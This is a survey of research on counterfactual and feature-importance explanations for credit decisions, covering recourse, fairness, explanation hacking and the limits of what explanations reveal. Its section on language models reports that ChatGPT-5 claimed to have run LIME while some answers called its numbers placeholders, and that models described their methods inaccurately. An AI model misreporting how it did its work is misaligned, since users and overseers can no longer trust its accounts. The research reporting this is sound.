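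Fang and colleagues estimated their equations from mortgage data with some help from expert knowledge, and they list these estimates as a limitation of their study. Wachter and colleagues had decided against causal models in 2017, arguing that accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They also defended treating features as independent when the aim is to find mistakes in the data. For example, if a missed payment on an applicant's record belongs to somebody else, deleting it doesn't change the applicant's income or debt.

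### What each applicant can change

Most recourse methods exclude features that nobody can change, such as age. But a pensioner may be unable to raise their income, and someone buying the cheapest house in town may be unable to ask for a smaller loan. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) adds such personal limits to causal recourse. Before the search begins, applicants state which features they cannot change (hard constraints), and they can also rank the rest by difficulty (soft constraints). The program then excludes the features they cannot change and penalizes changes to the difficult ones more heavily.

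The researchers tested this on artificial loan applications modelled on a German credit dataset. Applicants could in principle change four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The researchers had no data on real people's limits, so they assigned them at random. They then compared two programs. One was an exhaustive search that used the true causal equations and accepted only plausible results. The other was a neural network trained to produce recommendations quickly, with plausibility encouraged but not required.

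| Features each applicant could change | Exhaustive search: applicants given a route to approval | Neural network: applicants given a route to approval | Neural network: plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

The exhaustive search increasingly found nothing to recommend. The neural network nearly always returned an answer, but more and more of its answers described people who were unlikely to exist. Getting no answer seems better for the applicant than spending a year working towards an unrealistic goal.

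Soft constraints did less damage. Without them, the neural network's recommendations for 85% of applicants included a change they had ranked as hardest. Penalties that rose steadily with difficulty cut that figure to 3%, but also cut the share of plausible results from 89% to 53%. For the exhaustive search, the figure fell only from 61% to 44%, but the search still found a route for as many people as before.

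Budde and colleagues also simulated a population in which race had no effect on any feature or on the decision, but did affect which two features a person could probably change. Racial groups still differed in how much effort recourse took and how plausible it was, and non-white women fared worst. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have missed these differences. Because the simulation is deliberately simplified, it shows that such a gap is possible but doesn't measure its size among real borrowers.

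### The case for the format

Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. The usual citation for this is Tim Miller's 2019 review of research in philosophy and psychology. A refused loan applicant wants to know why the lender said no instead of yes, and a counterfactual answers that question. Feature-importance scores also rest on a contrast, but with a baseline the applicant may never have thought about.

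People also favour some contrasts over others. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants read about Anna, who picks one of two sealed envelopes, gets the harder of two multiplication problems and fails to win two chocolates. Asked to complete the sentence "Things would have been better for Anna, if …", most said she should have picked the other envelope. They could equally have said the organiser should have let her use a calculator. People seem to look for a change that was within the person's control, and a well-chosen counterfactual offers roughly that.

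A second advantage is that the lender can keep its model secret and the applicant does not need to understand it. Wachter and colleagues base this on an idea from the philosophy of knowledge, that a fact explains a person's belief if the person would not hold the belief were the fact different. In their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn, and the star sign explains the trust even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, a lender can truthfully say that a debt led to a refusal without showing that such debts cause people to default.

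A lender that follows the advice to offer diverse counterfactuals reveals more of its rule as it offers more of them. An applicant who received all three single-change sentences from the made-up lender, and guessed that the rule was linear, could work out that one missed payment weighs as much as 10,000 of income or debt.

Finally, a counterfactual is about the decision itself, and the lender can check it by submitting the altered application to the same system. If the system approves the application, the counterfactual is true of that system. LIME's linear model, by contrast, may fit the system badly.

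### Counterfactuals as evidence of fairness

*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* argues that people who receive a bad decision should care about explanations mainly because these can show whether the decision was fair. It starts from a version of liberal egalitarianism, a family of theories in political philosophy, in which only features plausibly under people's control justify treating them differently. Two kinds of counterfactual are relevant on this view.

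Positive evidence of fairness is a change within the applicant's control that would have led to approval. "You would have been approved if you had paid off $2,000 of debt" is better evidence than the same sentence with $5,000, and both are better than a sentence that also requires a change of career. Negative evidence is a change in something irrelevant, such as sex, that would not have altered the decision. This resembles a test in American discrimination law, which compares the complainant with a "similarly situated" person who was treated better. Courts have struggled to say how similar that person must be. A counterfactual avoids this problem by comparing the applicant with themselves, with one attribute changed.

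On this view, an explanation does not have to help the applicant next time. The missed payment is good evidence that the refusal was fair because the applicant could have paid on time, even though it is now too late. The paper also denies that lenders owe anyone recourse. A lender must justify blocking someone's access to credit, but once it has shown that the refusal was fair, giving advice is kind but not required. Similarly, job applicants would benefit from knowing other employees' salaries but have no right to know them. This moral argument is separate from the paper's claim that fairness is what people actually want from explanations, which the paper describes as speculative.

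An ordinary counterfactual can show that a decision depended on a protected attribute such as race. In the law-school network, the nearest counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that race affected their predicted grades. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways the decision depends on the facts. Evidence that a protected attribute was irrelevant requires a separate test, in which someone changes that attribute and runs the system again.

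A lender can pass even that test by leaving sex out of its data while using other features that differ between women and men. Fang and colleagues looked for this hidden inequality by measuring how far refused applicants were from approval. They used 9,195 US mortgages from 2018 and a model that did not take sex as an input. Lenders had granted all these loans, so the "refused" applicants were borrowers whom the model rated as too risky. Women and men had almost identical default rates and credit scores, but the women's average income was $88,000 and the men's $131,000. Refused women were further from approval than refused men, even when the model approved both sexes at equal rates. The gap varied considerably between runs. Penalizing it during training cut it by more than half with little loss of accuracy.

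Fang and colleagues treat such a gap as a reason to ask whether the lender could reduce the burden without taking on much more risk. They do not treat it as proof of unfairness, since one group may be further from approval for reasons that affect repayment. An auditor can measure the gap, but a refused woman who receives one counterfactual cannot know whether a similar man received an easier one.

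Ezzeddine and colleagues think that explanations can be unfair even when the decisions are not. In their example, two applicants have similar finances, but one is told that a salary increase of 10,000 would be enough, while the other is told to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. Their program therefore rewards similar advice for similar people and an equal choice of routes to approval for different groups. Giving similar people similar advice conflicts somewhat with tailoring advice to what each person can do, since applicants with identical finances may have very different lives.

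### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues identified several assumptions that people make, often without noticing, when they treat counterfactuals as advice. One is that applicants can change one feature without affecting other features or the rest of their lives. Causal recourse partly answers this objection by accounting for effects on other features in the model, but it misses effects outside the model, such as a second job leaving an applicant less time to care for a sick parent.

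Another assumption is that data can show how much effort a change takes. Dividing by the spread treats income as easy to change if incomes vary widely, but wide variation between people does not mean that any one person can easily move from a low income to a high one. Fang and colleagues set the difficulty of changing each feature separately, but their results still illustrate the problem. They calculated five plans for a refused mortgage applicant who earned $92,000. All five required a co-borrower and small changes to credit score, debt and loan size. By the researchers' measure, the most demanding plan took only 1% more effort than the easiest. Yet the extra income required ranged from about $7,000 to $99,000, and the larger amount would more than double the applicant's income. Asking applicants about their limits, as Budde and colleagues propose, is more informative than using the spread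 of the data, although a ranking still gives little information about how much harder one change is than another.

Counterfactual advice can also go out of date. If the lender changes its model before the applicant reapplies, someone who has done everything the explanation mentioned may be refused again. Fang and colleagues advise lenders to present such plans as illustrations, not commitments. A lender could instead promise to honour the target for, say, six months, but it would then have to lend on terms it might no longer think safe. This objection applies only to counterfactuals used as advice, because a later change to the model doesn't affect whether the applicant would have received the loan under the original one.

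Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that advice can imply judgments about how to live. A suggestion to reduce debt by cutting non-essential spending depends on a view of what is essential, and the applicant may consider donations to a church essential.

### Explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object more fundamentally to making recourse the main aim. They imagine a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mainly because of age. The applicant would have received the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. A program designed for recourse omits the first counterfactual because nobody can become younger. It gives the applicant only the second, so they don't learn that age was the main reason.

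That sentence also places the responsibility on the applicant. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give the analogy of a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer broke safety rules by using flammable materials. A landlord who wanted to give the tenants "recourse" could tell them that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed fountains there instead. This might be true, and the tenants could act on it in their next home, but it would be an absurd explanation of the fire. The age counterfactual is useless as advice, but it would at least give the 65-year-old something to challenge.

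A complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, and someone has to choose among them. The paper calls the abuse of this freedom explanation hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result looks statistically significant. A lender could search for the counterfactual that best hides a bias, or give customers and regulators different ones, without saying anything false. The paper treats this problem as peculiar to counterfactuals, which seems too strong, since a lender can also change the top reason in a list of feature-importance scores by choosing another baseline.

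They propose that explanations should aim first at understanding, meaning a grasp of the main things the decision depended on. The moon's gravity has some effect on an apple falling from a tree, but a person who knows only about the moon does not understand why the apple fell. They think someone who knows one remote counterfactual is in a similar position. They would still let lenders offer recourse, but as a "recommendation" alongside an explanation of the main reasons. They would also allow an explanation to include impossible changes, such as being younger, if those changes affect the model's output.

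The fairness argument leads to a similar result for the 65-year-old. The sentence about debt and income would count as positive evidence that the refusal was fair. But the lender would also have to test whether it would have approved a younger applicant with the same finances, which would reveal the role of age.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh concede that they have no method for finding the main reasons, and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for it. One possibility they suggest is to look for the counterfactual closest to the threshold, but they acknowledge that there is no single objective way to measure closeness. In the case of the made-up lender, three separate changes each add exactly ten points, and nothing in the rule makes one of them the main reason. Somebody still has to choose the scales for measuring closeness, so they could still search selectively, even though aiming at understanding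 removes one motive for doing so.

Their other safeguard limits the opportunity more directly. They want designers of explanation methods to register their assumptions in advance, as scientists register a planned analysis, and to keep to them even when the resulting explanation is unwelcome. The made-up lender would have to choose 4 or 20 as the scale for debt before it saw any applications, and send whichever explanation that scale produced.

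## Do the two formats give the same reasons?

Even if a lender fixed its baseline and distance scales in advance, it could send the refused applicant two explanations that point to different features. With the average applicant as the baseline, debt has a feature-importance score of only −2, the closest to zero of the three, yet clearing the debt would win approval. Missed payments score −8, but replacing the applicant's one missed payment with the average of 0.2 would raise the total only from 40 to 48, and the lender would still refuse.

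### A score is not a decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, attribute such mismatches to the difference between the score and the decision. SHAP and LIME normally explain the score, but a feature can change the score a lot without moving it across the decision threshold.

Their first example is abstract, but it works as a fraud detector. Suppose a card company records whether a payment was made abroad, at a casino and at night, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It flags any payment that scores 1 or more on this rule:

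Score = abroad + casino + 10 × abroad × night + 10 × casino × night

A night-time payment at a foreign casino scores 22. With zeros as the baseline, SHAP gives 6 to "abroad", 6 to "casino" and 10 to "night", so the time of day is the top reason for the score. But it never affects whether a payment is flagged, because a payment that is neither abroad nor at a casino scores 0 at any hour, and every other payment scores at least 1 even in daylight.

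One could fix this by computing the feature-importance scores for the decision itself, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. "Night" then scores zero and the other two features score 0.5 each. However, a system that flags a payment only if it is both abroad and at a casino produces the same three scores. The cardholder could have escaped the flag under the first system only by avoiding both the foreign country and the casino, whereas avoiding either would have been enough under the second. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also construct a system in which a feature scores zero although changing it alone would reverse the decision, because its effects cancel out across the different orders in which features can be added.

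The same repair changes the made-up lender's ranking. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, SHAP gives income two-thirds of the responsibility and gives debt and missed payments one-sixth each. The difference between −2 and −8 disappears because, once income is at the applicant's level, either of the other two features can bring the score below 50 on its own.

The objection has less force when an organisation uses the score for more than a yes-or-no decision. If a lender also uses the score to set interest rates, a feature that never changes who gets a loan can still cost borrowers money, and an explanation of the decision alone would leave that feature out.

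### Sets of features that reverse the decision

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that meets two conditions. Replacing the values of all the features in the set with chosen comparison values changes the decision, and replacing only some of them does not. In symbols, E explains the decision C(I) about a case I if

C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I), and C(I′(E′)) = C(I) for every smaller set E′ inside E

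where I′(E) is the case after the replacement. The second condition makes the set irreducible, which keeps out features that the change does not need. Unlike the search for the nearest approved applicant, this method fixes the new values beforehand and looks only for the features to switch. With the average applicant's values, the made-up lender's decisions are as follows.

| Features set to the average | Score | Decision |
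|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Refused |
| Debt | 42 | Refused |
| Missed payments | 48 | Refused |
| Debt and missed payments | 50 | Approved |
| Income | 50 | Approved |

The refusal therefore has two explanations: income alone, or debt and missed payments together. If the lender used a debt of zero as the comparison value, debt alone would be an explanation too.

One of the paper's three case studies uses 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest from Lending Club, a platform where people lend to each other. The researchers trained a model with 12 features on 70% of the loans and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 23%. They then explained four refusals in both formats, using SHAP applied to the decision and counterfactuals based on average values.

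SHAP ranked the size of the loan as the most important feature for all four loans. Loans 1 and 4 shared the same leading features, so their applicants might think the lender had refused them for the same reasons. But Loan 1 had six counterfactual explanations and Loan 4 had fifteen, and they shared only one, that the loan was too large. An average income alone would have got Loan 4 approved. For Loan 1, an average income would have worked only with another change, such as a longer credit history.

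The researchers then let only the loan amount and income vary for Loan 4. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either one would have been enough for approval. When the researchers lowered the permitted chance of default by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed to change both, but the SHAP weights stayed at 0.5 each.

These results favour counterfactuals if the applicant sees the full set. Fifteen explanations are a lot to read, though, and a lender that sends only one loses much of the advantage. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest ranking the sets by their relevance to the recipient, but again somebody has to decide how to measure that relevance.

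Counterfactual explanations depend on their comparison values as much as SHAP scores depend on the baseline. Loan 1 was $16,122 larger than average, but only $123 larger than a model based on approved applicants predicted from the applicant's other features. With those predictions as the comparison values, loan size no longer appeared in any explanation, and the only one left was that the applicant's income was $32,568 lower than predicted.

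### Necessary and sufficient reasons

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, think that the formats disagree because they capture different halves of a good explanation. A feature's value is necessary for an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. It is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever the other features are. Since few features in a real model are fully one or the other, the paper measures both by degree:

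α = Pr(xⱼ = a is a cause of y\* | xⱼ = a and y = y\*)

β = Pr(y = y\* | xⱼ ← a)

Here y\* is the actual outcome, a is the actual value of feature j, and the arrow means holding the feature at that value while the others vary. The analyst chooses the range of situations that both probabilities cover. For counterfactuals, feature j is a "cause" only if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. The necessity α is then the share of changes to j alone that change the outcome, and the sufficiency β is the share of situations in which the outcome stays the same.

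Suppose the refused applicant's income can be 40 or 50, their debt 10 or 0, and their missed payments 1 or 0. Each feature is fully necessary for the refusal, since changing any one of them brings the score to 50. But none is close to sufficient. With income held at 40, the lender refuses only one of the four combinations of debt and missed payments, so β for income is 0.25.

A second applicant has the same income, a debt of 60 and six missed payments. Either the debt or the missed payments would guarantee a refusal, even if the other were zero and income were 50. Each is sufficient for refusal, but neither is necessary, because correcting one leaves the other. A counterfactual has to change both, while feature-importance scores would give each its own large weight.

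Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactuals show which feature values are necessary for an outcome, while LIME and SHAP lean towards showing which are sufficient, because these two methods measure how strongly a value pushes towards the outcome as other features vary. The link to sufficiency is rather loose, since both methods average a feature's effects rather than count how often the outcome stays the same as other features vary.

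To measure necessity, the researchers took LIME's or SHAP's top features for 200 cases in each dataset and searched for counterfactuals that changed only one of those features. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let the search change everything else. They ran the searches with the DiCE program and with Wachter and colleagues' method.

On a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing any one of the three highest-ranked features reversed the decision in fewer than half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing features outside the top three worked almost every time. This comparison favors the lower-ranked features because the search could change all 17 of them together but only one of the top three at a time. The sufficiency result is harder to dismiss. Holding a top feature fixed hardly ever prevented a reversal, so measured sufficiency was close to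 zero.

Features with higher importance scores were still generally more necessary. On Lending Club data, the grade that the company gives each loan was the dominant feature under every method, and changing LIME's top feature alone nearly always produced a counterfactual. Even so, DiCE could usually reverse the decision without changing the top feature, which kept that feature's sufficiency below 20%.

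The researchers also computed importance scores from sets of counterfactuals by counting how often each feature changed. On the German data, DiCE's two most frequently changed features were the number of existing loans at the bank and the number of people the applicant had to support. LIME ranked these features 13th and 18th. The correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP stayed below 0.25 and was sometimes negative.

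Some of this disagreement comes from the programs, not the formats. DiCE is designed to produce varied counterfactuals, which makes it more likely to change minor features. On the German data, scores from Wachter and colleagues' method agreed more with those from LIME and SHAP than with those from DiCE. On a hospital dataset with 222 features, LIME and SHAP scores had almost no correlation with each other. An auditor who used only LIME might have concluded that the hospital model relied mainly on patients' complaints, whereas both SHAP and DiCE gave demographic features a larger role.

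*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) replaces these sampled frequencies with logical guarantees. It defines a type of counterfactual that is certain to change the prediction and that complements explanations listing features sufficient for the original prediction. For models built from many decision trees, finding one such counterfactual takes about as much computation as finding one such list. The definition requires no measure of distance, which removes one arbitrary choice, but a recipient may still face several valid explanations.

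### Hybrid methods

Other researchers have tried to combine both kinds of information in one method. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, score each feature by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, compute SHAP with counterfactuals as the baseline (CF-SHAP). Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, extract importance scores from the search for counterfactuals. For the refused applicant, these methods could give the following results.

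| | SHAP with average baseline | Responsiveness score | CF-SHAP | GradCFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | 0.55 | −3.3 (raise) | 1 |
| Debt | −2 | 0.10 | −3.3 (lower) | 1 |
| Missed payments | −8 | 0 | −3.3 (lower) | 10 |

The responsiveness scores allow income to become any whole number of thousands from 41 to 60, and debt any from 0 to 9. Eleven of the 20 possible incomes reach the threshold, so income scores 0.55. Only one of the ten possible debts does, so debt scores 0.1. The missed payment stays on the record, so it scores zero. Like principal reasons, the method gives a short list of features, and it scores each one by how often changing it would change the decision. But the scores depend on the permitted range. If income could go up to 100, its score would rise to 0.85, although the applicant would be no more likely to get a better job.

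Cheon and colleagues tested four-feature explanations on data about 5,842 applicants for home-equity credit. With a logistic regression model, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations included no feature that could win approval if changed alone. Much of that failure was unavoidable, because only 41.0% of refused applicants could succeed by changing a single feature. Another 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% could not succeed at all. The SHAP explanations included a sufficient feature for 22.7% of refused applicants, just over half of those who had one.

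Responsiveness scores name only useful features, but they cover changes to just one feature at a time and don't show which way or how far to change it. On another credit dataset, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, refused them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. A counterfactual would have given this person a target. People with no responsive features also get an empty list. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the usual explanation from applicants who have no route to approval and alerting developers or regulators, but these applicants may still want to know why the lender refused them.

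CF-SHAP stays closer to ordinary feature-importance scores. The figures in the table use the applicant's three single-change counterfactuals as the baseline. All three score 50, so the feature-importance scores add up to −10, the applicant's shortfall, split equally among the three changes. Albini and colleagues add an arrow to each feature, pointing from the applicant's value towards the counterfactuals' average.

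Using counterfactuals as the baseline keeps the Shapley guarantees and compares the applicant with people they might plausibly resemble instead of a remote average. But the scores no longer show which changes together would reverse the decision. The three equal scores could mean that any one change is enough or that the applicant must make all three. Choosing the counterfactuals also brings back the problem of measuring distance. In tests on three public datasets, with the 100 nearest suitable cases as the baseline, CF-SHAP did best at suggesting changes that would reverse a decision, though the researchers had devised the measure themselves.

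Combining the formats in this way can also filter out changes that don't matter. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses counterfactuals as baselines for medical data and adds up each feature's effect along a path from the counterfactual to the real case. Subtracting one image from the other, by contrast, can highlight small artefacts of the counterfactual that barely affected the model's decision.

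GradCFA keeps full counterfactuals and produces the importance scores as a by-product of the search for them. The search adjusts the applicant's features step by step, balancing closeness, the number of changes, plausibility and variety. At each step, it records how steeply the model's output responds to each feature. It then averages these slopes and reports their size without the sign.

The scores therefore show which features the model was sensitive to during the search, but not whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. They also do not add up to any gap. For the made-up lender, the slopes are the same everywhere, so every applicant would get scores of 1, 1 and 10. The scores depend on units too, so measuring income in single pounds or dollars would cut its score to 0.001. Sanderson and colleagues designed the method for neural networks, and it does not apply directly to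 decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has no useful slope.

### When language models explain themselves

Large language models can produce both formats on request, without a separate explanation program. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two agree. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether two shop listings are for the same camera. A matching mistake could put a stranger's missed payment on an applicant's file.

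The researchers tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1-8B on ten datasets. Newer models have since overtaken all three. For each pair of records, the model had to give an answer, an importance score for every field, and a counterfactual, which is an edited pair that would reverse the answer. The three prompts were a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request with ten worked examples. The researchers measured agreement in two ways, as the share of the total importance score that fell on the fields changed in the counterfactual, and as the share of changed fields that were among the top-scoring ones. The ranges below cover the three prompts.

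| Model, as labelled in the paper's figure | Importance on changed fields | Changed fields among the top-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 72–78% | 32–37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28–43% | 14–36% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6–34% | 1–45% |

The paper's text contradicts these labels, describing Claude's agreement as higher and ChatGPT-5's as low. Its description of how each model responded to the prompts would match the figures if the labels for these two models were swapped, so the study doesn't establish which of them was more consistent. Agreement was much lower when the models scored and changed individual words. For every model and prompt, on average no more than 5% of the changed words were among the top-scoring ones.

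The first measure can also overstate agreement, because a counterfactual that rewrites every field automatically covers 100% of the importance. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues therefore check both whether a language model's counterfactual changes the answer and whether it is minimal. The counterfactuals typically did change the answer. In the entity-resolution study, the models' own counterfactuals failed in roughly a fifth to a third of cases, while those from CERTA, a separate program that tests many edited records, always worked.

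Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had produced their explanations and collected 20 answers from each. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave its formulas, but some of its answers described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". LLaMA's account changed from record to record.

Both Claude and ChatGPT-5 said they had built their counterfactuals by editing the most important field first. If so, most of the changed fields should have been among the top-scoring ones, but at most 37% were, under either reading of the labels. The two formats agreed better when separate programs computed them by repeatedly changing the records and rerunning the model. That takes many more calls to the model, so the researchers also tried using the model's own scores to narrow the search. This kept most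 of the reliability with a tenth to a hundredth of the text processing.

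## What can a recipient safely conclude from either format?

Recipients use either format to judge situations that the explanation doesn't cover. Günther and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in a current account. The bank suggests raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant calculates that a pay rise of $5,000 a year would make it possible to save the missing $10,000 by age 34, and plans to reapply then. The plan is sensible, but it works only if the bank's model behaves in ways that the advice doesn't guarantee.

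### What people read into an explanation

The applicant expects to get the loan even if the final balance is $15,000, and even though their age and income will have changed by then. They probably also expect the bank to give similar people similar advice. Günther and colleagues turn these expectations into three properties. Here f is the scoring function, t the threshold, x the applicant's present data and x′ the counterfactual.

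- Monotonicity means that overshooting does no harm. If the advice is to raise a feature, f stays at or above t however much further that feature rises.
- Stability of the counterfactual means that each feature has a range around its value in x′, and f is at least t for every combination of values within those ranges.
- Stability around the input means that there are similar ranges around x. The bank refuses everyone within them, and would approve each of those people after the same change, x′ − x.

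The made-up lender's rule has all three properties if the target includes a small margin. With an income of 51 instead of 50, the applicant's debt could rise slightly and they would still get the loan. The nearest possible counterfactual has no such margin, because it lies on the edge of approval.

A complex model can lack any of these properties. In the credit model from Cheon and colleagues, one applicant's result changed from approval back to rejection as their credit use fell, so that person could lose the loan by doing more than the advice required. Or suppose the bank's model requires applicants over 33 to have $18,000. The applicant who returns at 34 with $14,000 has done what the bank suggested and is still rejected. If a quirk in the data makes the model approve only balances between $14,000 and $14,050, a neighbour who starts with $4,100 and also saves $10,000 is rejected too. The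 bank could send the same letter with any of these models, so the applicant cannot tell which kind it uses.

Recipients may draw similar inferences from feature-importance scores. In another example from Günther and colleagues, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease, and SHAP gives a 43-year-old patient's age a score of −0.22. The doctor can't safely assume that age has a similar score for other patients of about 43, because in one model the scores of patients of nearly the same age differed even in sign. If the doctor plots the age scores of many patients and they rise with age, the doctor still can't safely conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. Raising one patient's age and leaving everything else alone lowered the predicted risk, even though the age scores of similar patients rose with age.

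This can happen because a change in age may also alter the scores of other features. For example, the model might treat chest pain during exercise as a danger sign only at certain ages, and a plot of the age scores leaves that out. The plot shows exactly how the prediction changes with age only if the model is additive, meaning that each feature's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others.

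### When does an explanation carry information?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation allows any reliable conclusion about other cases. Their definition starts from F, the set of all scoring functions that the recipient considers possible. Learning the applicant's score narrows F to F_predict, the functions that give that score. Learning the explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the functions for which the explanation is also correct. Now draw a random sample S of other people and look only at the scores the functions give them. The explanation is informative if

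Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

This means that, for at least some samples, the explanation rules out a pattern of scores that was possible before. This is a weak requirement, but whether an explanation meets it depends on how complicated the model might be.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, not guaranteed to be the nearest | any continuous function, or a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth, or a function of limited steepness if the counterfactual's score is given too |
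| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Slope of the score at the applicant's position | any differentiable function | a function whose slope is limited and changes only gradually |

A counterfactual doesn't let the recipient rule out any pattern of decisions about other applicants. For any pattern of approvals and refusals among 1,000 other applicants, a sufficiently flexible function can produce that pattern while refusing this applicant and approving the counterfactual.

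SHAP can be fooled even though it depends on the model's outputs for many artificial people, because all of these people share at least one exact value with the applicant. If features vary continuously, nobody in a random sample has the applicant's exact income or debt, so a deep enough tree can give each person in the sample any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values. This is true even if the recipient knows that the model is additive, as long as each feature's own effect can be arbitrarily jagged.

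Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. A consumer group that collected 10,000 refusal letters could therefore rule out nothing with certainty beyond what the decisions themselves showed.

The one exception is when the lender can guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest possible one. The model must then refuse everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is, however complex it is. But this does not show that anyone beyond the counterfactual would get the loan, which is what someone saving towards a target needs to know. Programs that generate counterfactuals also cannot normally give this guarantee, because they search by rules of thumb.

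The theorems concern what a recipient can conclude with certainty. A recipient with good reason to think the lender's model is fairly smooth can still make a reasonable guess, and Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work. They accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong guess does little harm. Their results cover tabular data rather than text, and the SHAP proof does not directly apply to features such as the number of missed payments, for which many people share the same value.

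The definition also gives a counterfactual no credit for the one other case it settles, which is the applicant's own file with only the stated changes, because a random sample will almost never contain that exact file. That case matters to the applicant, although few people can reapply with nothing else different.

Even an informative explanation may be nearly useless. A decision tree that asks up to ten questions has at most 1,024 endpoints, each giving one score. One endpoint belongs to the applicant, and the remaining 1,023 could give that many other people any scores at all. A counterfactual uses up one more endpoint. It counts as informative because it reduces the number to 1,022, but no applicant would notice the difference. Günther and colleagues call their criterion necessary but by no means sufficient.

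### Similar applicants can get opposite advice

Even with a simple model, it may be impossible to give every applicant useful advice and give similar applicants similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved this for both formats in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They treat each explanation as a list with one number per feature, which for a counterfactual is the change in that feature. A method provides recourse if, whenever a good enough result is within the person's reach, the list points towards one. It is robust if a tiny change in the person's data never changes the list abruptly. For almost any definition of a good enough result, there is a continuous model for which no method can both provide recourse and be robust.

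Suppose a lender approves loans of up to 20 months or at least 40 months and refuses everything in between, and applicants can change the length they request by at most 15 months. Someone who asks for 22 months can succeed only by shortening the loan, and someone who asks for 38 only by lengthening it. Between 25 and 35 months, either change would work. The method must therefore give a negative number at 22 and a positive one at 38. If the number changes gradually, it must be zero somewhere between 25 and 35, and an applicant there gets no advice despite having two ways to succeed. If it jumps, an applicant asking for 29 months may be told to shorten the loan while one asking for 31 is told to lengthen it.

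Van Erven's struggle to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired the paper's example, a checker that accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Darkening the background would have got one rejected photo accepted. But LIME, SHAP and two other methods each gave every pixel about the same score, so following the scores would not have changed the contrast.

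The conflict disappears if the nearest approved position is always unique, as it is for a linear model, but it can return if the model includes even one squared feature. Fokkema and colleagues would give priority to recourse and suggest offering a set of options instead of a single one. In the loan example, both applicants would then read "shorten to 20 months or lengthen to 40". The conflict also limits what a program like Ezzeddine and colleagues', which rewards similar advice for similar people, can achieve with one suggestion per person. If two similar applicants get opposite advice, neither can conclude from this that either of them got bad advice.

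### The provider chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get. A bank that refuses a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation against it, yet the bank chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and, for SHAP, the baseline. Researchers have shown that a provider can make either format misleading.

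A provider also has wide discretion over which explanation to give, without doing anything improper. On the German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. When they tried one person's counterfactuals for one model on another model that had made the same decision, fewer than half still worked. They argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason, so an outside examiner cannot say that the provider picked the wrong one.

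Sensible-looking scores are also poor evidence that a model is sensible. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast-cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

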